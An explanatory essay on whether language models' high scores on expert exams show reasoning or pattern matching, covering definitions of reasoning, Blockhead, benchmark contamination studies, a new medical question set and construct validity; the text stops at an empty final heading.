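# Reasoning or pattern matching: what language models' high scores on expert questions show

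## What is the difference between reasoning and matching patterns?

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of text. Such models now answer exam questions in medicine, engineering, physics and other technical fields as well as human experts, and often better. Scores on this task, which researchers call domain question answering, rose fast. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) turned medical board exams into a test for machines, and the best method they tried got 36.7% of the English questions right. Three years later, OpenAI's GPT-4 ranked between the 80th and 99th percentile on graduate admissions tests, according to figures collected by Millière and Buckner (2024) in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*.

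Researchers still disagree about what such scores mean, even as the models have improved. A model might reach a right answer by working through the problem. It might also choose the answer that usually goes with similarly worded questions, like a student who has read thousands of old exam papers but understood few of them. Both methods earn the mark, but only the first is reliable when a question differs from the old ones. The science writer John Pavlus describes evidence on both sides in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). In a well-known critique, Apple researchers found that models' accuracy collapsed on surprisingly simple puzzles. Yet models soon won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in a single attempt.

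### How the models learn

To train a language model, developers collect an enormous amount of text (encyclopedias, academic articles, books, websites, computer code) and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of text, such as "The cat is on the", and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that really came next becomes a little more probable. After billions of these adjustments, the model writes fluently but has no particular tendency to be truthful or useful. Developers therefore usually add a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank alternative answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and its scores guide further adjustments to the first.

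A reasoning model gets further reinforcement learning that encourages it to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) describes the usual method as training on many worked examples, followed by reinforcement learning that favours long written working, commonly with a reward for a correct final answer. Earlier models would also produce a chain of thought if the user asked. In *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, Melanie Mitchell recounts that adding the phrase "Let's think step by step" substantially raised scores on several tests. It is a separate question whether the written steps reflect what actually produced the answer, a property researchers call faithfulness.

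Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers. Four of them come up very often. MedQA, which Jin and colleagues built, has multiple-choice questions from professional medical board exams, 12,723 of them in English and the rest in Chinese. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has multiple-choice questions on subjects from nutrition to philosophy. GPQA has graduate-level science questions that its makers call "Google-proof" because a web search should not be enough to answer them. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions by specialists in dozens of subjects. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) explains that its makers wrote the benchmark because models had already passed 90% on MMLU.

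### Memorisation, association and search

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) is the most explicit recent attempt to distinguish reasoning from pattern matching. It describes three ways of getting a question right.

Memorisation, in their sense, is the near-exact reproduction of a sequence of tokens from the model's training data. It fails if the wording changes more than slightly. Their example is an MMLU question that asks for the name of the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", which nobody could work out from the question without already knowing the term.

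They call their next category comprehension. It covers answers that come from learned associations between tokens, without step-by-step deduction. "Association" would be a plainer name, since a teacher would mean nearly the opposite by "comprehension". Unlike memorisation, association still works when the question is paraphrased. In the sample question, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the options are a race track, populated areas, the desert, an apartment and a roadblock. The link between "people" and "populated areas" is enough to find the answer.

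Reasoning, finally, is a search. It starts from the concepts in the question and passes through intermediate concepts until it reaches a connection with the answer. Formally, a question $x$ gives rise to a series of states

$$s_1 = f_1(x),\quad s_2 = f_2(s_1),\quad \dots,\quad s_k = f_k(s_{k-1}).$$

Each state $s_t$ records what the search has established so far, and each operation $f_t$ depends on the state before it. A stopping test $H$ checks each state, and the search ends at the smallest $k$ for which $H(x, s_k) = 1$. So the intermediate results determine both what to do next and when to stop. A fixed sequence of operations does not qualify as reasoning by this definition, however long it is.

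One of their examples is a problem from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The letters A to L are split at random into six pairs, each pair is written in alphabetical order as a two-letter word, and the words are sorted alphabetically. The task is to find the probability that the last word contains G. There are 10,395 possible pairings, and the solver has to notice that G can be either the first or the second letter of the last word and count the two cases differently. If G comes first, its partner is one of the five letters H to L, and the other four of those must pair with letters before G, which gives 1,800 pairings. If G comes second, the solver must work out that the last word can only be FG before counting the 5! = 120 pairings. The probability is therefore 1,920/10,395, or 128/693.

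The taxonomy is useful, but it sorts questions by what they appear to need, not by how a given model answered them. If the solution to the G problem has been on the web for a year, a model trained afterwards can simply recall 128/693. This is one form of contamination, the presence of benchmark questions in the training data. A benchmark's name is also little guide to what its questions need. Nwadike and colleagues find examples of all three categories in Humanity's Last Exam, including a pure recall question that asks for the man who looks like a porcupine in all the pictures (Saint Sebastian, because of the arrows).

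### Steps that nobody writes down

A language model produces each token in a forward pass, in which signals go once through a fixed number of layers. Because that number does not increase for harder questions, Nwadike and colleagues argue that a single pass cannot carry out a search of unlimited length. Writing out intermediate steps gets around this limit, because the model can use those steps as input and continue from them.

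Those who proposed the definition say it does not rule out reasoning that is never written down. They point to Stephen Hawking, who reasoned as well as before after he lost the ability to speak, and they grant that a model's reasoning can be internal too. They prefer written steps as evidence because outsiders can read a chain of thought but usually cannot inspect the inside of a frontier model (one of the most capable models available at a given date).

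The formal statement is stricter than the concession, though. Many exam problems take only four or five steps, each dependent on the last. A network with dozens of layers could in principle carry out those steps in one pass, without searching open-endedly or deciding when to stop. A chemist who did the same in her head would get credit for reasoning, and it is hard to see why the network should not.

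There is some evidence that models compute answers without writing out the steps. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports tests in which researchers changed the numbers in problems and had reasoning models answer without written steps. The models gave the answer to the original problem about 30% of the time. The researchers take this as partial memorisation and conclude that the models mostly recomputed. That reading is generous, because an answer that differs from the original may also just be wrong. The researchers also reworded the questions, and the models, again without written steps, typically got more than 70% right in at least one of ten attempts. This is evidence against word-for-word recall, but weaker evidence against association, because a reworded question keeps the same associations.

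The strict definition has another drawback. Networks sometimes memorise their training examples and only much later begin to answer new ones correctly, which researchers call grokking. Nwadike and colleagues classify this as comprehension, arguing that it involves no explicit search. But a network that has found a general rule for a class of sums will handle unfamiliar sums very differently from one that links "people" with "populated areas". Putting both in one category hides the difference that matters most for trust. It seems better to drop the requirement of open-ended search and define reasoning as reaching an answer through intermediate steps that depend on the particular problem and on one another, whether or not anyone can read them.

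### Reasoning as indifference to the irrelevant

One can also ignore the process and define reasoning by behaviour. Someone who reasons about a problem should give the same answer when only its irrelevant features change. Højer puts this idea, which goes back to the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's work on rational choice, into symbols. Write $\kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ for the probabilities that a model assigns to the next token after the text $x$, and let $T$ be a set of changes to the text that preserve its logic. The model is approximately invariant if, for every change $t$ in $T$,

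$$V_T\big(\kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid x),\ \kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid t(x))\big) \le \epsilon_T,$$

where $V_T$ is the total variation distance, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities lie, and $\epsilon_T$ is a small tolerance. Højer adds a condition for rules of inference. If a rule $r$ leads from $x$ to $y$, the model should give $y$ a probability of at least $1 - \delta_r$, with $\delta_r$ again small.

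Invariance is appealing because anyone can check it without looking inside the model. In a perturbation test, the field's main method, researchers change a question in a controlled way and compare accuracy before and after. But invariance fails as a definition of reasoning, because it is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

Invariance to rewording is too broad a criterion for reasoning. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now nicknamed Blockhead, whose builders had stored a sensible reply to everything an examiner could ask. If it had an entry for every rewording, it would be perfectly invariant while only looking up replies. Højer would accept this point, and holds that even excellent scores on both measures would show only that a model's outputs are stable.

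Requiring strict invariance would also imply that many people cannot reason about simple everyday situations. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday puzzles with two possible endings. In one, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Many people get this wrong, although they do well when the soup is on the stove. In another, Ali is north of something and turns around. People judge Ali's new position more accurately when the object is a city than when it is a painting, although the geometry is the same. Average human accuracy was 71%. The mistakes were not just carelessness, because in a second group of 70, participants who saw a puzzle again tended to repeat their mistakes and would even justify them. Two frontier models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2,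 did better than the people, at 90% and 87%.

So invariance, meaning that an answer stays the same when irrelevant details change, is useful evidence about reasoning but a poor definition of it. Tests should also check that the answer changes by the right amount when relevant details change.

### One reactor, four questions

A problem from a first course in chemical engineering shows how the three strategies differ. Liquid flows through a stirred tank at $v = 10$ litres per minute. In the tank, a dissolved substance breaks down at a rate proportional to its concentration (a first-order reaction), with rate constant $k = 0.2$ per minute. How large must the tank be for 80% of the substance to react (a conversion of $X = 0.8$)?

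Stirring keeps the whole tank at the concentration of the liquid that leaves it, which is a fifth of the inlet concentration $C_0$. In steady operation the amount that reacts each minute, $k\,C_0(1-X)\,V$, equals the amount that goes missing from the stream, $v\,C_0 X$. The inlet concentration cancels:

$$V = \frac{vX}{k(1-X)} = \frac{10 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.2} = 200 \text{ litres}.$$

Now replace the tank with a plug-flow reactor, a long tube in which the liquid moves along without mixing. The concentration starts high and falls on the way, so each thin slice of the tube has its own reaction rate, $dC/dV = -kC/v$. Adding up the slices gives

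$$V = \frac{v}{k}\ln\frac{1}{1-X} = 50 \times \ln 5 \approx 80 \text{ litres}.$$

The tube can be smaller because most of it works on more concentrated liquid, where the reaction runs faster.

Suppose a model's training text included the original question and many other stirred-tank problems. The table shows the answers each strategy, used alone, would give to the original and to three altered versions. These are worked examples, not measurements of an actual model.

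| Version of the question | Memorisation | Association | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stirred tank, as above | 200 L | 200 L | 200 L |
| Flow raised to 12 L/min | 200 L | 240 L | 240 L |
| Plug-flow reactor instead of tank | 200 L | 80 L or 200 L | 80 L |
| Stirred tank, a tenth of the feed bypasses it | 200 L | 180 L or 200 L | 360 L |

The columns show the same answer to the original question, so a grader can't tell which method the model used. Changing the numbers exposes memorisation but doesn't rule out association, because a model that links "first-order", "conversion" and "volume" with the familiar formula only has to put the new numbers into it. The model then does real arithmetic, but it has chosen the formula by association.

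The plug-flow version is a less decisive test than it looks. A model that follows the stirred-tank pattern will wrongly answer 200 litres. But textbooks print the logarithmic formula next to the words "plug-flow reactor", so a model can pick the right formula from those words without understanding why mixing matters.

The bypass question is harder to answer correctly by matching cues. Of every ten parts of the substance that arrive, two can leave unreacted. One of those goes through the bypass, so the tank can let through only one of the nine parts it receives, and its own conversion has to be 8/9. With $v = 9$ and $X = 8/9$, the formula gives 360 litres. The tank must be almost twice as large as without the bypass, even though less liquid enters it. A model that changes only the flow in the old formula gets 180 litres. The question doesn't give the 8/9, which has to be worked out before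 the formula can be used. But textbooks contain bypass problems too, so a model trained on enough of them could match this one to a pattern, and the same could eventually happen with any single question.

### What the training does not settle

Many sceptics argue that because language models are trained only to predict text, they can only learn which words go together.

Training a network to predict text does not imply that it only matches patterns, because training favours whatever computation improves its predictions. Suppose a network is partway through a worked reactor solution it has never seen, and the text reads "V =". Guessing a number that is common in such places will sometimes succeed, but doing the calculation will succeed much more often, so a network that could do it would predict better. Whether training ever finds that computation is an empirical question about the finished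 network. Networks can also get answers right by memory alone. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which deep networks learned the labels of millions of data points, even though the labels were random and there was no principle to discover.

Millière and Buckner use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for describing a system in simple terms, such as statistics, matrix multiplication or next-token prediction, and concluding from that description alone that it cannot do anything more sophisticated. By the same logic, a piano could not produce harmony because it consists of hammers that hit strings. The sceptic has to show that a system of that kind is incapable of the thing in question. Millière and Buckner propose instead to treat Blockhead as the null hypothesis and see whether experiments on trained models refute it. They themselves think language models are more than Blockheads.

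*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) is the best-known attempt to supply the missing proof of incapacity. It defines meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents that speakers use them to convey, and argues that a system with access only to the expressions cannot learn this relation. In the paper's thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two islanders and learns to predict their replies. It can keep up small talk and even answer a description of a coconut catapult with "Cool idea, great job!" But when one islander is chased by a bear and begs for help making a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has never connected the word "stick" with the object.

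It is doubtful how far this argument about meaning applies to reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues observe that mathematics, logic and constraint puzzles run on explicit rules and do not require sensory experience. The reactor balance is similar once one has the equations. Bender and Koller also limit their claim to systems trained on form alone. They allow that tests bundled with computer code, which pair inputs with expected outputs, would give a suitably equipped learner partial grounding. Current models are trained on human rankings and rewards for correct answers as well as text, so the argument would need more work to apply to them. One of its examples is also out of date. Bender and Koller had the 2019 model GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals", got nonsense, and suggested that the sum was beyond any pure language model. Models have since won Olympiad gold medals by solving far harder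 problems, though they had a great deal of extra training.

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, relies more on experiment. He argues that a language model performs "approximate retrieval", rebuilding a plausible continuation word by word from patterns in its training text, and that people mistake the result for reasoning. His group tested GPT-4 on Blocks World, a toy domain where a planner must stack blocks into a given arrangement, and about 30% of its plans worked. When they disguised the names of the objects and actions, GPT-4's performance fell sharply, although the logic of the problems was unchanged and ordinary planning software had no trouble. This is good evidence that GPT-4 relied on association, but weaker evidence about language models in general, because GPT-4 predates the reasoning models. Kambhampati also sets a high bar for reasoning, since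 he counts a good guess only if the solver can establish from first principles that it is correct.

Højer's more recent scepticism is open to the piano objection. Højer describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a rule that turns each context into probabilities for the next token, and concludes that what looks like reasoning is statistical inference. But a pocket calculator also fits that description, with every probability equal to zero or one, and it can still add numbers. Højer makes a stronger point that the training objective doesn't guarantee logical consistency.

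Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe a survey of 480 language researchers that year. In it, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed. Mitchell and Krakauer warn against inferring much from test scores. BERT, an early model, came close to human performance on a test of argument comprehension, but researchers then found that words such as "not" helped to predict the right option. When they removed those cues, BERT did no better than chance. Such a cue is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer but isn't the reason it is right.

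They also raise the possibility, which neither camp much likes, that correlations on a large enough scale might serve the same purpose as human understanding. If so, it is unclear why anyone should still call those correlations spurious. However, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell explains why AI does not "think" or "reason" like humans. That leaves open whether it reasons in some other way.

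### Recognition in human experts

Human experts match patterns too. An experienced doctor often recognises shingles at a glance, from the band of blisters on one side of the body, and works through the alternatives only when something does not fit. Nobody thinks less of a diagnosis made this way. After years of seeing cases, the doctor can diagnose most patients without working through the alternatives.

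Studdiford and Lupyan go further and suggest that pattern matching is how neural networks, including brains, solve problems in general. Their puzzles concern everyday situations, so they cannot show that a physician or an engineer works this way on a hard case. Mitchell accepts that people reason better about familiar things, but adds that they can, at least sometimes, ignore a problem's content if they have the time and a reason to. Mitchell also discusses counterfactual tasks, which are familiar tasks with one of the usual rules changed, such as arithmetic in an unusual number base. GPT-4 did much worse on these than on the ordinary versions, but often better than chance. The researchers who tested it concluded that memorisation and reasoning can coexist on a continuum.

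A single answer can therefore contain both pattern matching and reasoning. A model may recognise the reactor problem as a stirred-tank problem by association, and then work out the 8/9 that the bypass requires. The doctor who recognises shingles may then notice that the rash crosses the midline, and start the diagnosis again.

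## Why can a high score not settle which one a model is doing?

A grader who sees only a model's answers cannot tell how the model reached them, either on the reactor question or on a whole examination.

A benchmark contains a finite set of questions, $Q$. The score depends on the answers to those questions and not on how the model reached them. But more than one procedure can produce any given list of answers, and at least one of them, copying from a stored list, involves no reasoning. So two procedures $p$ and $q$ can agree on the whole benchmark,

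$$p(x) = q(x)\quad\text{for every } x \in Q,$$

and still work differently and give different answers to questions outside $Q$. They get the same score, and nobody can work back from the score to the procedure. Philosophers call this underdetermination, because the evidence fits several incompatible explanations. Nwadike and colleagues borrow the term when they describe accuracy as an "underdetermined proxy" for reasoning.

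The argument does not make all the explanations equally likely. A professor who marks a student's paper has the same problem and can usually ignore it, because no student can memorise tens of thousands of old questions in a term. A language model has read a large part of the public web, so an examiner cannot assume this about a model. How much a score should change one's mind depends on how well the model could have done without reasoning:

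$$\frac{P(\text{reasoning}\mid\text{score})}{P(\text{recall}\mid\text{score})} = \frac{P(\text{score}\mid\text{reasoning})}{P(\text{score}\mid\text{recall})}\times\frac{P(\text{reasoning})}{P(\text{recall})}.$$

If a model that reasons and a model that recalls would both get about 90%, that score is about equally likely in either case, so it is almost no evidence of whether a model is reasoning or recalling.

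### A machine that looks everything up

Blockhead, the machine that stores a sensible reply to everything, is the extreme case. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagined programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies make sense. When an interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the interrogator replies with C, the machine finds those that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

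This machine could pass as intelligent in any hour-long conversation, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every reply in advance. He compares it to a man called Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. Jones's games are brilliant, but they aren't evidence that he can play chess.

Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it. The argument about benchmarks doesn't require a conclusion that strong, because a benchmark covers only a few hundred or a few thousand questions, while Block's machine would respond sensibly in every possible hour-long conversation.

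The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block does the sum himself. He starts from an estimate that English has about $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. An hour has room for perhaps 100 such sentences, so the list would need

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

entries, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. He was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a definition is wrong if something unintelligent could satisfy it, even in a world with different physics.

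This reply works for a definition, but it doesn't help explain what an actual model is doing, because an actual model has a limited number of parameters. Suppose the flow, the rate constant and the conversion in the reactor question can each take 100 values. A lookup table then needs a million rows for that one question, while a single formula covers every case. A model that gets the answer right whatever numbers the user picks must contain something more compact than a table.

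*On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) describes Dowe and Hajek's proposal that a program passing the test should count as intelligent only if it is also of reasonable size, so that it has to compress its information about the world. McDermott doubts that even the giant table would be unintelligent, because someone could generate it automatically from a complete computer model of a mind, and it would then be an optimised version of that mind.

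The objection from size is weaker against benchmarks, though, because a table of all the English questions in MedQA would fit easily on a phone. Compactness doesn't prove reasoning either, since a learned link from the words "first-order" and "conversion" to a formula is also compact. So the realistic alternative to reasoning is remembering well-known questions and using learned associations to answer similar ones.

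### When recall beats reasoning

Imagine two models. The recaller gets 95% of familiar questions right but only 30% of unfamiliar ones. The reasoner gets 85% of both. If a share $f$ of the exam is familiar, the recaller can expect to score

$$0.95f + 0.30(1-f) = 0.30 + 0.65f.$$

On an exam with 90% familiar questions, the recaller scores 88.5% and the other model scores 85%. On an exam with 20% familiar questions, the recaller scores 43% and the other model still scores 85%. The two models tie when the share of familiar questions is $f = 0.55/0.65$, or about 85%. A hospital that used the first exam to choose between them would buy the recaller, and would discover the mistake when it treated patients with unusual conditions.

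An examiner could try to tell the two apart by giving each model two equally hard exams with different shares of familiar questions, $f_1$ and $f_2$. By the equation, the reasoner's score will stay the same, while the recaller's will change by $0.65(f_1 - f_2)$. But the examiner has to know which questions are familiar to the model, and the developers of leading models rarely publish their training text.

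### How questions get into the training data

A model's training text may include a benchmark's own questions or near copies of them (item contamination), or many other questions of the same type (task contamination). Nwadike and colleagues illustrate task contamination with school maths problems. A model that has seen three may have to reason to solve the fourth, but after 10,000 it may be able to solve the next by completing a familiar pattern. That is plausible but not inevitable, because people learn to reason about maths problems by doing many of them.

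Anyone who has the training text can check for item contamination by searching the text for word sequences that also appear in the benchmark. Developers often do this before training so they can delete the matches. The search misses paraphrases, translations and discussions that reveal an answer without quoting the question.

Without the training text, researchers have to test the model itself for signs of contamination. They can measure how well it predicts the benchmark's wording, see if it can complete a question from a fragment, or write new questions of the same kind and compare the scores. Task contamination is harder to detect because there is no specific text to look for. The natural check is to test the model on an unfamiliar type of question, but a lower score may only mean that those questions are harder.

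Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) made the best-known comparison with new questions in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They started with GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school maths problems that OpenAI released in 2021, and had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style without help from language models. They called the new set GSM1k and took great care to match the difficulty. In 15 minutes, human solvers managed an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. Other people, shown four old problems and one new one, picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing.

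The accuracy of some models fell by up to 8% on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, whose accuracy fell by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems, so it can't have relied only on memorized answers.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the models with the largest drops had memorised GSM8K. For each model they calculated the average log-probability per character of the benchmark's text,

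$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th token, $x_{<i}$ is the text before it and $c$ is the number of characters. A high value suggests that the model has seen the text before. Models with higher values did tend to drop more, but the correlation was only 0.36. One of the largest drops came from a maths model with a fairly low value. The researchers suspect that its training on solution steps had leaked information about GSM8K's solutions, even if the problems themselves were never in the data. The Llemma models showed the reverse. Their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training text, but the models did about as well on the new set. So this kind of detection can miss real contamination and can also raise the alarm over contamination that makes no difference.

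Comparing a model's scores on GSM8K and GSM1k can reveal whether it has memorized particular problems, but it can't distinguish association from reasoning. GSM1k's writers imitated GSM8K as closely as they could, so a model that had learned which operations usually go with which phrases would do equally well on both sets. The comparison is also mainly of historical interest now, because the top models already scored above 95% on GSM8K by mid-2024 and evaluations have since moved on to Olympiad problems.

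A year later, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found more direct evidence of memorisation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. They cut off the ends of questions from MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, and let models continue the text. One fragment read "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The full question is about whether $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, but nothing in the fragment hints at $2^{24}$. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B supplied the missing words exactly and then gave the correct answer, 7.

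When a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, was given the first 60% of each question, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. For Llama3.1-8B, a Meta model of similar size, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a May 2025 version of another benchmark, LiveMathBench, which was too new to be in the training data, the Qwen model's figures fell to 0.0% and 2.0%.

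This helped to explain other researchers' report that reinforcement learning improved Qwen models' maths even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues repeated the training on randomly generated arithmetic expressions, which the model could not have memorised. On these, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. They concluded that random rewards had helped on MATH-500 by making memorised answers easier to retrieve. Anyone looking only at the MATH-500 scores would have thought the model was learning to reason better.

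However, the Qwen model did more than recall. It improved on the random expressions when the rewards were correct, and it did fairly well on recent problems that it couldn't complete from fragments. But a model that fails the completion test could still be contaminated, because it may remember an answer, or the trick that a problem depends on, without remembering the wording.

Contamination also affects frontier models. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of the problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI, which had put the set together, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. Many of the hidden tests rejected correct solutions, which makes scores too low, and the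 set was contaminated.

OpenAI used GPT-5 to test what GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized, with 15 turns of questions per task. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original programmer's fix or specific details of the task description. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both when given only the task's identification number.

The faulty tests and the contamination made each other worse. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a function with a particular name. A programmer reasoning from the description, however well, could not know that name, but a model that remembered the original fix could supply it.

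It isn't always clear what should count as a leak. In one task, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its chain of thought that the parameter was added around version 4.1 of Django, a popular web framework. An experienced Django programmer might know that too. OpenAI published examples but no count of the affected tasks, so it's hard to say how much of the best score at the time, 80.9%, was due to recall. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

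### Three hundred new medical questions

One way to avoid item contamination is to write the exam after training the models. Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with MedEvalArena, which came out in November 2026. Six leading models from late 2025 wrote difficult multiple-choice questions in the style of medical board exams, then judged the questions. An accepted question needed at least four judges to find it logically valid and at least four to rate its medical accuracy at least 3 out of 5. Each model contributed 50 accepted questions, and all six answered all 300.

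The researchers compared the questions with 206,578 public items, including MedQA and the medical parts of MMLU, and found no near-duplicates. The models scored between 85.7% and 91.7%, and showed no consistent advantage on questions they had written themselves. A model that only recalled published questions could not have scored this well, so the result is good evidence that high medical scores don't depend on having seen the exact questions.

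Physicians answered 90 of the questions and got 85.6% right, against 94.4% for the models as a group. This comparison favors the models, because the group's answer counted as correct whenever at least three of the six picked the right option. On the full exam, the average for a single model was 88.2%. Only one doctor answered each of 30 questions, and accuracy on these was 73.3%. Two doctors answered each of the other 60, with a third to settle disagreements, and they got 91.7% right. The doctors were specialists in internal medicine, neurology or surgery, while the full exam covered 31 specialties. The difference between 85.6% and 94.4% was not statistically significant ($P = 0.08$). The safest conclusion is that the models did at least roughly as well as the doctors.

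High scores do not show whether the models reasoned. The search for duplicates covered exact matches and shared runs of ten tokens, so it would miss a standard case that had been reworded. Since language models wrote the questions, many of the questions may follow patterns common in the training text. Prem and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not exclude "memorized or benchmark-like outputs".

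The screening could also have favoured questions that models find easy. Four of the six models were significantly more likely to give a question top marks for medical accuracy if they had answered it correctly. On the 79 questions that got top marks from every judge, the models' average accuracy was 98.3%. Clearer questions may be easier, and the accepted questions do seem sound. The physicians flagged 17 of their 90 as doubtful, and another doctor upheld the official answer every time. But no doctor systematically reviewed the rejected questions, so if the panel threw out a valid question because it was unusual enough to confuse the judges, the mistake could have gone unnoticed.

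### Does the exam measure reasoning at all?

Even an exam with no contamination might have low construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for things like personality, which nobody can observe directly, and reasoning is similar.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks, with a team of 29 experts. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they wanted to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In 81.3% of the benchmarks, at least part of the scoring checked whether the model's answer exactly matched the reference answer, which takes no account of how the model got there.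 The review only goes up to 2024 and mostly leaves out benchmarks from companies, so practice may have improved.

Bean and colleagues use the example of GSM8K, whose problems require reading, logic and arithmetic, all mixed into a single score. They consider it a generally valid test of grade-school maths but have reservations about treating it as a test of logical reasoning. They have a similar worry about the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the source of the earlier problem about pairs of letters. Candidates can't use calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A good result may not carry over to problems with awkward numbers.

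A medical licensing exam works for human candidates partly because examiners can assume things such as years of study, practice with patients and an ordinary human memory. People who pass tend to have other abilities that the exam doesn't test. Models might not have those abilities, and in a multiple-choice exam they may also pick up clues from the answer options.

Comparing benchmarks with each other can help test whether they measure the abilities they are meant to measure. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 17 on capabilities and the rest on safety. Capability benchmarks from different categories often ranked models as similarly as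 those from the same category did. Accuracy scores on one social bias test ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias tests did.

The result means that the word "reasoning" in a benchmark's description is poor evidence that a high score came from reasoning. It does not establish that reasoning benchmarks measure knowledge instead. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and larger models tend to be better at most things, so differences in size could explain the result. In the same way, children with bigger feet tend to be better readers because they are older.

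### Evidence that can tell them apart

Other evidence can solve this problem, but more marks of the same kind won't. One approach is to change the questions so that different strategies lead to different answers, as the bypass did in the reactor example. No finite number of changes can rule out every alternative to reasoning, but the more kinds of change a model handles correctly, the more special assumptions the remaining alternatives need.

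A model's written steps are evidence of how it reached its answer only if they match the procedure it used. Wu and colleagues found coherent working even in correct answers that the Qwen models had given to incomplete questions, so a model may be able to recall the steps along with the answer.

Researchers can also study a model's internal computation. In the bypass problem, they could look for a trace of the intermediate result, 8/9, and then alter it to see whether the final answer changes as the formula predicts.

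Finally, they can give models problems that nobody had solved when the training data was collected. The training text may well contain the methods needed to solve such a problem, but it can't contain the solution.

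## How much does the exam format give away?

Most of the exams that models score well on are multiple choice, so each question lists the right answer with a few wrong ones.

Suppose the stirred-tank question offered 40, 80, 200 and 250 litres. The wrong options come from likely mistakes: 40 and 250 leave a factor out of the formula, and 80 is the answer for a tube. A model guessing at random would still have a one-in-four chance of picking the correct answer, 200. If a model used the right method but slipped and got 20 litres, it could try again because 20 is not on the list. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) saw this behaviour in every model they tested for *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. The models usually tried to solve the problem without the options first, and if their answer was missing from the list, they started again or checked the options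 one by one.

The wording of the options can also hint at the answer. Students learn to distrust options in medical exams that contain "always" or "never", and to look for the odd one out. A model trained on thousands of exam papers could pick up the same habits, and others that nobody has named.

Guessing is the easiest of these effects to correct for. If a model either knows the answer or picks at random among $n$ options, and its accuracy is $a$, then the share of questions it knows is

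$$s = \frac{a - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}.$$

On an exam with four options per question, a score of 40% corresponds to knowing 20% of the answers and guessing blindly on the rest. This correction for guessing is rough, because a model may rule out two options without knowing the answer, but it makes exams with different numbers of options easier to compare.

### Answering without the question

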